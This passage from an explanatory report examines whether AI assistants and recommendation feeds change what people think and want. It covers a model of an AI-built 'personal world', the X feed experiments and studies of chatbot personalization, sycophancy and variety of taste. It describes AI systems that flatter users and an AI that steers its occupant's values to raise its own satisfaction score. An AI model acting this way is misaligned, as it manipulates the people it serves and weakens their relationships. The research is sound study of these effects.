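where V₀ and M₀ are their starting points. At the default values k is 0.15, so the occupant moves 0.15/0.25, or 60%, of the way to the AI's initial mistake. Suppose an axis runs from −1 for solitude to 1 for company. The occupant arrives at 0 and the AI wrongly guesses 0.5. Both settle at 0.3, and after 16 steps only about 1% of the gap between them is left. From then on the AI's model is accurate, because the occupant has become more like it.

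Random exploration keeps the pair moving a little. If the occupant tries out a new leaning, the AI follows part of the way and pulls the occupant back the rest of the way, so at the default values 40% of the change survives. These surviving changes add up to a slow random walk. After 10,000 steps, the pair would typically be about 0.04 from where it settled with the paper's default amount of exploration, and about 0.6 with the larger amount from the 0.8-unit shock experiments. In an open world that stayed still, E would keep pulling a wandering person back, but nothing does this in a closed world, so the occupant's values can drift slowly away from where they settled.

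How close the occupant's values come to freezing depends on how fast the AI learns. The share of each change that lasts is λ/(λ + k), which is 87% for an AI that updates completely at every step. If the AI never updates, λ is zero and no change lasts, so the occupant ends up exactly where the AI first placed them and returns there after every experiment. This is the model's version of initial reward, and the only case in which a closed world freezes its occupant's values completely.

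A safeguard that Tomašev and colleagues propose for the open world would not help in a closed one. They suggest that an assistant weaken its influence whenever its user falls far behind the environment. In a closed world the environment is the AI's own model, so after the first few steps the occupant always appears up to date.

Closed worlds would also be very sensitive to anything their AIs had in common. If every AI's model has even a slight pull towards the same developer values C, an occupant's values can settle only at C, since no environment pulls the other way. At the default settings, with a developer pull of 0.001, occupants would move halfway to C in roughly 1,200 steps and more than 99% of the way in 10,000. In the open world, the two people kept half of their original difference under a pull a hundred times stronger.

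### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that each environment has one best set of values. Someone who kept opposing torture while their society came to accept it would count as badly adapted, and an assistant that held them to their old values would count as harmful. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and note that anchoring people to their past could protect them from some harmful changes. This objection defeats the claim that the lag is a loss, but the formula for the lag still holds because it requires only that something outside the assistant influences the person, whether for good or ill.

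A single list of values with the same learning rates throughout is also a crude model of a person. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. These can conflict, and they change for different reasons, such as hunger, a new job or growing old. An assistant that learns from daily choices might track a man's wants from hour to hour while relying on a ten-year-old understanding of what he thinks his life is for.

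The assumption that influence is linear matters most in the closed world. In the model, an assistant whose values are twice as far away pulls twice as hard, and the occupant and the AI always settle somewhere between their starting points. Other closed-loop models behave differently. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) simulates a reader who prefers news that confirms their opinion and a recommender that maximizes clicks. The reader's opinions tend to become more extreme, and this effect is linked to how well the recommender performs. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) explains that in an early one-user model of this kind, extreme opinions bring more engagement, which encourages recommendations that make the opinions more extreme still. If occupants also prefer content that confirms their opinions,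 the 60% figure can't be used to predict where they will end up.

These models also suggest that an AI that learns faster may not be safer. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) presents a mathematical analysis in which a recommender with a perfect model of its user often drives the user's interests to extremes quickly. The best remedies it found were to keep recommending some items at random and to keep enlarging the pool of items. A personal world could do both, but items that an AI invented from its picture of the occupant might add little that was new.

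The linear model has no place for confidence either. People in it learn from their surroundings as readily at the last step as at the first. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model people and an AI who are all estimating some unknown quantity and become surer as evidence comes in. A person tells the AI what they believe, the AI absorbs it and repeats it, and the person takes this as independent support. Everyone counts the same evidence again and again. With N participants, one of them the AI, they are certain never to settle on the truth if

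(N − 1)ab > 1

where a is the AI's trust in each person's belief and b is each person's trust in the AI's. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. For 100 people and one AI, it is enough for a and b both to be slightly above 0.1.

Qiu and colleagues argue that personalizing an AI only shrinks the echo chamber to a single user. By their formula, it also makes lock-in harder, because with one person and one AI the product ab has to exceed 1, so at least one of them must trust the other more than itself. That is a lot of trust to place in a chatbot, but a person could reach it more easily in a personal world, where the AI's opinion could come from a doctor, a newspaper and an old friend who all seemed independent. The theorem concerns questions with a true answer, which many questions of value may not have, and their evidence from real chatbot use is mixed. Still,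 the theorem describes something closer to freezing than to a lag, because each round of agreement leaves the person surer and so less responsive to anything new.

The most doubtful assumption is that assistants pull people towards their own past, since they can also pull in other directions. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. More importantly, the assistant they describe has no satisfaction signal to raise. An AI with such a signal would pull its occupant towards whichever values scored best, and would then have an incentive to keep the occupant there, as it does with the ordinary Bob under real-time reward.

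## Have recommendation feeds been shown to change what people think and want?

Experiments have shown that feeds can modestly change some political opinions. There is much less evidence that they change what people want. The most informative study so far, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), took place on X, formerly Twitter.

### Switching the algorithm on

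In 2023, X users could choose between two versions of their feed. The chronological version showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic version reordered those posts, hid some of them and added posts from other accounts. Gauthier and colleagues recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, surveyed them, and randomly assigned each person to one version for about seven weeks that summer. X had no part in the study. Participants earned $2.50 for using their assigned feed and completing a second survey, which 4,965 of them did. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

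Three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, so the random assignment produced two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, the researchers could compare those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed. Among the other 3,759, they could see the effect of switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one.

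Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2), and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0). These intervals are wide, so the true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimates.

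A survey with many questions will produce some striking results by chance. To guard against this, Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile.

The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, or on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other. The combined measure of the two moved by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. The experiment found drift in people's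 opinions of a foreign president, which are less of a lasting commitment than belonging to a party.

People's opinions shifted in the same direction as the posts they saw. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were only 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organizations were 58% less common. The change in opinions seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, although Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to compare such groups reliably.

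### Switching it off

Giving the algorithm up did not move people back. The table shows how each group answered at the end of the seven weeks.

| Feed before → feed during the experiment | Shares Republican priorities | Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
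| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic → chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

A small sample can't explain the lack of change, because this part of the study had three times as many people as the other. When people gave up the algorithm, the combined index moved 0.02 standard deviations further in the conservative direction, which was not statistically significant.

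The three groups that had used the algorithm at any point gave roughly the same answers, although one had used it for only seven weeks and the others had started before the study. This would make sense if the algorithm shifted people's views once, within weeks, and those views then stayed the same. But the researchers randomized people only within each starting group, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Comparisons between the two halves of the table are therefore weaker evidence.

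Gauthier and colleagues found that the accounts people followed were a likely reason for the asymmetry. Those who switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. If they then used a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) than in the feeds of people who had never switched, an increase of about 60%. Participants who gave up the algorithm kept following the same accounts. An algorithm can therefore still affect what people see in a chronological feed after they turn it off, through the accounts it led them to follow.

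The asymmetry may instead reflect differences between the people in the two starting groups. People who change a default setting may care more about control and react differently to the same posts. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the groups to match on age, education and similar traits, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

It is also unclear how much of the persistence came from changes in people's attitudes and how much from the accounts they still followed. Gauthier and colleagues point to experiments in which people stopped using Facebook altogether. This reduced political polarization in 2018 and reported support for Trump in 2020, though the 2020 effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These results suggest that some attitudes last only as long as people keep seeing content that supports them. That would do little to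 help the occupant of a personal world, who could tell the AI to stop adjusting things but would still live among the neighbours it had picked.

### What the Facebook and Instagram experiments could miss

Before the X study, the best evidence came from the 2020 US election, when Meta worked with academics on experiments with its own users. In one experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*). These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Related experiments that reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts had no effect on attitudes either. *Are claims that social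 media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center podcast episode with Guess, concluded that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization".

But these experiments only took the algorithmic feed away from people who had already been using it. If researchers took half of a group of fluent readers out of school for a term, both halves would still be able to read at the end, but that wouldn't show that schools don't teach reading. A chronological feed full of accounts that someone found through the algorithm is a poor substitute for the inaction baseline, in which they would never have used the algorithm.

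This makes the Meta results less reassuring, but they are still not evidence of harm. Facebook's algorithm may have had no effect on attitudes, and nobody has tested switching it on. The X study also gives no reason to suspect a hidden effect on affective polarization, since it found none in either direction.

### Changing which posts people see

Changing people's feeds can affect hostility between parties when researchers make the change for that purpose. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes two experiments on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. For a week, a browser extension rearranged the algorithmic feeds of people in the treatment groups. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the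 other party and support for undemocratic practices, and posts with at least four were counted as hostile. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, and the other added more of them from the participant's own side. The study was completed by 1,256 people.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). Across all groups, about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey. That survey took place the day after the experiment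 ended, so the experiment did not measure whether the change in warmth lasted longer.

A larger study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X at once for six months. Some alternatives promoted posts that might appeal across party lines, and another added news from a range of reliable sources. Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a typical person by about one percentile. The extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their ordinary feeds on their phones.

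People in Stray and colleagues' treatment groups also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. An AI that adjusted these feeds to raise reported satisfaction might therefore have undone the changes, even though they made people less hostile.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes an experiment on a miniature social media platform. Nearly 500 people reacted to short arguments on political and social topics, and about 1,000 others then read feeds that different algorithms had assembled from those arguments. Readers tended to find the most engaging posts interesting and insightful, even though those posts were more likely to leave them with polarized and inaccurate beliefs. The results varied a lot by topic, and the platform was far simpler than a real one.

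Engagement can be a poor guide to what people approve of. Researchers surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. According to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them, because people often engage with what they disagree with. The study did not test whether anyone's values changed, but it suggests that X's feed is an imperfect stand-in for a world that tries to please its occupant, since much of what the feed promotes gets engagement by annoying people.

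### Tastes and lasting values

Evidence about tastes is harder to interpret, because a person's choices can change for several reasons. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) study a short-video platform's campaign to encourage people to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling viewers to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among users who got the campaign, overall use rose by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

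Luo and colleagues think that many of these users already liked celebrity videos, but the recommender had shown them too few to detect this. The campaign produced new data, which changed what the recommender showed them afterwards. In terms of Tomašev and colleagues' model, their explanation means that the system's estimate of the user's preferences became more accurate while the preferences themselves stayed the same.

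Some people may instead have acquired a taste for celebrity videos by watching them. Either way, they would watch more of them, and the recommender would learn to supply more. The experiment is good evidence that a brief change to a feed can have lasting effects through what the system learns, but it cannot show whether people already liked celebrity videos or came to like them partly because of the feed.

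Choices can also change because people learn something. In a field experiment on a film-recommendation site, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of bringing a film to someone's attention from the effect of telling them how well it is likely to suit them. They report in *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* that the information matters more, particularly for less experienced viewers. If a woman who has always avoided westerns watches one because the site predicts that she will love it, her belief about that film has changed, but her taste in films may not have.

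None of these experiments tracked people's deeper values over several years. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the journalism researcher Ramón Salaverría says that a seven-week study cannot show the effects of years on social media. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán adds that nobody knows whether the effect of X's algorithm grows or fades with time.

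The studies also didn't test whether a feed makes people easier to please, which is what an AI like Bob's would be trying to do. Switching on X's algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. But posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts in the chronological one, so people may just have found them more entertaining. A direct test would be to show everyone the same posts at the end and check whether those who had used the algorithm were easier to please.

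The pattern on X doesn't look much like Bob's case either. An AI that moved people to wherever they would score highest might send different people in different directions. X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts both for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%) and for Republicans and independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%), and the average shift in opinion was to the right. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks this was a by-product of promoting engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative at that time and place. Gauthier and colleagues note that a platform's effects may also depend on what its owner wants.

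A feed is also a small and fairly public part of life. The median participant in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment had X open for 19 minutes a day. Other people wrote the posts, and many more could read and dispute them. A personal world would be private and last all day, so its influence could be far stronger. But scaling up the measured effect in proportion to time would give a poor estimate, especially if opinions shift within a few weeks and then level off, as the answers from X users suggest.

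## Do AI assistants that know their users change what those users want?

Experiments lasting up to four weeks have found that AI assistants can make people more eager to confide in an AI and slightly less satisfied with human company. The amount of information the assistant had about its users made little difference. None of these experiments showed that an assistant changed anyone's lasting values.

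A change in what someone wants can be shallow or deep. Suppose a man is deciding whether to turn down a promotion so that he can look after his father. Talking to an assistant might leave him thinking more about his career for the rest of the afternoon, a passing shift in emphasis. He might get into the habit of taking such decisions to the assistant instead of calling his brother. Or he might come to believe, and go on believing for years, that children owe their parents less than he once thought, which, unlike the other two, would be a change in his values.

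### A shift in emphasis that soon faded

In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), Rahman, Sadek and Desai asked 200 US adults to write advice on three real dilemmas that set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, a 23-year-old wanted to move out of the home where he did most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability. After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

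Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for at most ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think, without promoting any value or recommending a decision.

The people who had talked to a chatbot then gave more weight to personal concerns. Compared with the readers, they had moved by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot. A shift of that size would take someone from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentile. The change came mainly from higher ratings for self-enhancement values, such as success and power.

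The third dilemma took about six minutes and involved no AI. By the end of it, the gap between the groups had disappeared. Roughly two-thirds of the gap closed because the chatbot users moved back, and the rest closed because the readers also drifted towards personal concerns.

Participants' ratings of the chatbot did not reliably predict how far their priorities moved, so a system that monitored those ratings would probably have missed the change. Even a brief shift can matter if someone makes an important decision while it lasts. The man offered the promotion, for example, might accept it that afternoon. The AI running a personal world could also repeat the same emphasis every day, and nobody has tested whether the resulting shifts add up to a lasting one.

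### How much personalization added

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot started afresh each day. Another group's received a summary of the earlier conversations. A third group's received a profile the researchers had generated from a long questionnaire about the user's personality, life events and hobbies.

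People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and found it more competent and useful. These ratings rose at about the same rate whether or not the chatbot knew anything about its user. Participants also became more accepting of people seeking friendship from chatbots and sharing intimate things with them. Akbulut and colleagues attribute most of these changes to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the changes could also have come from answering the same questions day after day.

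Personalization did make a difference to a few results:

- After the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with a profile. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so the wording of its instructions may explain the gap. The profile group later caught up somewhat.
- People whose chatbot remembered them revealed personal information at a faster-growing rate, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did.
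- People with the unpersonalized chatbot or the one with memory became less comfortable asking other people for advice. The profile group did not, and ended up 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable asking experts than the unpersonalized group. The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire seems too mechanical to replace a human adviser, but they did not test this.

A longer experiment also found that memory had little effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest, while others were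 cold and formal. Half the participants had a chatbot that could also draw on past conversations.

Participants noticed the memory, rating it at 84 out of 100 compared with 33 for chatbots that had none. But it had no detectable effect on how much they liked the chatbot or on their emotional and social health. It shifted their view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by only 3 points out of 100, while relationship-seeking behaviour shifted it by 14. Even people whose chatbot remembered nothing thought that a relationship-seeking one was more personalized, so a warm manner can apparently make people feel that a system knows them.

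These results are only weak evidence that a personal world would be harmless. Both experiments personalized a chatbot by giving it facts about its user. The AI in Bob's case also learns which of its actions change him and uses this to increase a satisfaction signal, which neither chatbot did.

### Turning to an AI instead of a person

There is more evidence about habits, although much of it concerns what people say they would do. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), working with OpenAI, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the experiment, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose to talk to a human.

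Among the 981 people in the final analysis, the share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. These changes depended on what people had talked about.

| Topics | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

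Using ChatGPT every day for non-personal purposes barely changed people's choice of confidant. But interest in confiding in an AI rose almost as much in the open-ended group, which is the closest to ordinary use, as in the group assigned to personal topics.

However, the groups already differed at the start, when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment would rarely produce such a large gap. Dropout may explain it, since the final analysis covered only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled. People who disliked discussing personal matters with an AI may have been more likely to quit if assigned to do so. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences but couldn't adjust for everything that made some people stay.

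They also ran two experiments in which 944 people spent five minutes describing a recent emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

Most of this gap seems to have come from people who warmed to talking to a human, rather than from a strong pull towards AI. Among people assigned to the AI, the share choosing an AI rose only from about 68% beforehand to 70% afterwards, while among people assigned to a stranger it fell from about 62% to 46%, though the questions before and after differed slightly. People found strangers much less judgmental than they had expected, which an occupant who only ever met AI characters could not discover.

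People who talked to the AI also rated its emotional support much higher than they had expected. Their taste in company may have stayed the same while their beliefs about what an AI could offer changed.

Kirk and colleagues found a change that is harder to explain as learning. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the relationship-seeking chatbots left people sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month had increased their wish for future AI companionship by 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). A single conversation had no detectable effect on this wish a month later.

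Overall, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, the addiction-like pattern Gausen described. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

An AI rewarded for the time users spend with it could still benefit from this pattern, but one rewarded for making each conversation as engaging as possible would gain less and less from seeking a relationship over the weeks.

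Stated wishes may not translate into behaviour, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked about people's actual contact with others in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The two-week group met more people in person, spent more time socializing and felt less lonely than the one-day group. They still felt less lonely two weeks after they had gone back to using AI.

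Most of these users said they mainly used AI for productivity. While going without it, some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to an AI. Their assistants may therefore have changed their habits, reducing their contact with others, without making them want that contact any less.

### Flattery and other people

Sycophancy can affect how people treat each other. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where most people would think they were wrong, and read a reply that either backed them or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or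 non-sycophantic chatbot.

Sycophantic replies made people 28% and 21% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship in the imagined disputes, and 10% less willing in the real ones. They also made people more certain that they were right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. Both effects were smallest in the conversations about real conflicts, which most resemble ordinary use.

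Flattery may not explain all of this. In the imagined disputes, the alternative was a reply that sided against the participant, which may have made people more willing to apologize than no advice would have. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the paper's preprint that the sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or how that person might see the conflict.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply they received, although an AI had written every reply. Believing this did not detectably change the effect of flattery, which was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. The AI in a personal world could therefore flatter the occupant through a neighbour, and the flattery might work best if the neighbour was known for being blunt and honest.

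*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer study of 1,364 people, with a neutral chatbot as the comparison. Over three weeks, some participants held 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of the same model, while others had no chatbot. Many of the topics involved doing something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so flattery had more opportunity to do harm than in an average conversation.

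Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-life social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

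This is compatible with the increase in socializing that Zhao and colleagues found, because Ibrahim and colleagues compared two kinds of chatbot, while Zhao and colleagues compared using AI with going without it. Having an AI available might reduce how often people meet, while its flattery affects how they feel about the meetings they still have.

The drop in satisfaction seems to have come from participants comparing the chatbot with the people in their lives. Those in the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot, and this narrow gap statistically accounted for part of the drop. They felt this way even though the chatbot remembered none of their earlier conversations.

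Sycophancy could therefore cause preferences to drift through a feedback loop. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions of the chatbot, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A system that learned from such choices would flatter more people more often. If flattery then made human company less satisfying, the AI would seem better by comparison. Its scores could rise because it had changed its users, as in the case of Bob, even though its advice had not improved.

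Different studies support different parts of this loop, mostly with small effects, but no experiment has tested the whole loop. The loop also wouldn't affect everyone the same way. Almost half of those 500 people preferred the neutral or challenging chatbot, so a world that adapted well to each occupant might offer some people flattery and others disagreement.

### Lasting values and the missing years

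Rahman and colleagues measured values directly, and the shift they found disappeared within the same session. The other experiments mostly measured intentions, opinions of AI and satisfaction with other people, which may change while values stay the same. For example, a woman who refuses to apologize to her sister because a chatbot took her side may still care about forgiveness as much as before.

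A few results come closer to a change of values. After a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, Kirk and colleagues' participants were 4.9 points out of 100 more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious, a belief that could affect whose interests they think they should consider. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a five-minute chat with a chatbot told to change people's moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later, while a neutral chat had none. They also cite a half-hour exercise that still affected people's reported values after four weeks. Deliberate attempts to influence people can clearly have effects that last for weeks, but that is a short time for values, which are supposed to guide a life.

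To show that an assistant had changed its users' values, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use it, measure their values for years and check whether any change carried over into parts of life where the assistant played no role. The controlled trials described in *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lasted three to twelve weeks, and ChatGPT has existed only since 2022. Psychologists already have questionnaires that could track values over time, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that the field still needs long-term records of people's conversations with AI, along with measurements of how those people change.

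Keeping participants would be difficult. Kirk and colleagues lost 11% of theirs in four weeks. At that rate, a study would have about 22% of its participants left after a year and 1% after three years. Researchers could keep more people by asking less of them, but would then have less control over how people used the assistant. Mitchell and colleagues add that volunteers may not be typical users, and that people may talk differently when they know researchers are recording them.

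The inaction baseline would also be hard to establish. According to surveys that Akbulut and colleagues cite, about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults use AI every day. Anyone willing to avoid it for ten years would probably be unusual in other ways.

Assistants also change quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. In a ten-year study, participants would soon want to stop using an assistant that stayed the same, but if the researchers updated it, they would struggle to tell which version caused any change they found.

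Following people who already use assistants would be easier, but it would leave cause and effect unclear. Ibrahim and colleagues note that surveys have linked frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression. The conversations might cause the distress, or distressed people might be more likely to seek them out.

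## Does tailoring make people more alike or more different?

Personalization can make people more different while narrowing the range of things each person chooses. Language models that give everyone similar help have more often made people's writing and ideas more alike. Only one of the experiments below measured people's values directly, and it found no sign that those values were converging.

An average change in preferences can't show whether people have become more alike or more different. Suppose a chatbot raises everyone's interest in success by one point on a ten-point scale. Someone at 3 moves to 4 and someone at 7 moves to 8, so they are still four points apart.

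### Two kinds of variety

Shannon entropy measures variety in bits. If p is the share of a person's time that goes to each thing, the person's entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A person's variety can be measured as the entropy of their activities, in bits. It is 0 for someone who does only one thing and 1 for someone who divides their time equally between two. Suppose Maya and Tom listen only to jazz and opera. Their pooled variety is the entropy of their combined listening, with each person counted equally.

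| | Average within-person variety | Between-person variety | Pooled variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both divide their time equally | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Maya 90% jazz, Tom 90% opera | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Maya only jazz, Tom only opera | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both only jazz | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, pooled entropy equals average within-person entropy plus the between-person part. To see why, write p and q for the two people's shares and m for the average of the two. The between-person part, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

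½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Splitting up the logarithms turns this into H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), which is the pooled entropy minus the average within-person entropy.

If Maya and Tom both enjoyed opera and jazz, and then Maya gave up opera and Tom gave up jazz, a company that tracked only the variety of music the two enjoyed between them would see no change. But each would have lost half of what they used to enjoy, and they would no longer have any music in common.

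### Podcasts and films

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a Spotify experiment in which something like this happened. For two weeks in 2019, 852,937 paying users who had never streamed a podcast on Spotify saw a shelf of ten podcasts on their home screen. One group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. The other saw podcasts a model picked for each user, based mainly on the music they listened to.

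Personalization increased podcast streams by 28.90%, mostly because more people tried a podcast. Among those who did, the entropy of the categories they listened to was 11.51% lower. The paper also reports a 5.96% rise in "aggregate diversity", which is how far each listener's mix of categories is from the average mix. Despite its name, this measures variety between people, not the variety of everyone's listening pooled together.

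The 11.51% figure compares people who streamed a podcast in each group, and personalization may have attracted listeners with narrower interests. Holtz and colleagues therefore separately estimated the effect for people who would have streamed podcasts with or without personalization, and found a similar fall in variety. The categories are a crude measure of variety, though, because a single podcast with two category tags counts as more varied than a podcast with one. Part of the fall could therefore reflect how Spotify labels its podcasts.

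Listening also became 3.31% less varied in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed, compared with 17.70% on the home screen. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may therefore affect people's preferences. But the shelf disappeared once someone had streamed a podcast, so anyone who wanted the next episode had to find it elsewhere in the app, even if their taste hadn't changed.

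An earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found the opposite. Recommendations left individual variety the same or slightly higher and reduced aggregate variety. Holtz and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with four people who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. A recommender then gives all four A and B. Average within-person variety rises from 0 bits to 1, while between-person variety falls from 2 bits to 0. The two experiments used different algorithms, and Lee and Hosanagar measured how sales were spread across products, while Holtz and colleagues looked at categories.

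In the working paper *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues estimate what would happen if Netflix used simpler recommenders. An older personalized method, matrix factorization, would reduce engagement by 4%, and recommending whatever was popular would reduce it by 12%. Both would also make viewing less diverse. The estimates come from a model of viewing data, which the researchers checked against an experiment that altered people's recommendations.

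The Netflix result is compatible with the fall in individual variety on Spotify. A recommender that sends everyone to the same hits can reduce variety across Netflix's customers as a whole, even if some of them watch a wider range of titles because of it. Personalization helped moderately popular titles most, which also suggests that it spreads viewing beyond the hits.

### Letting an AI choose

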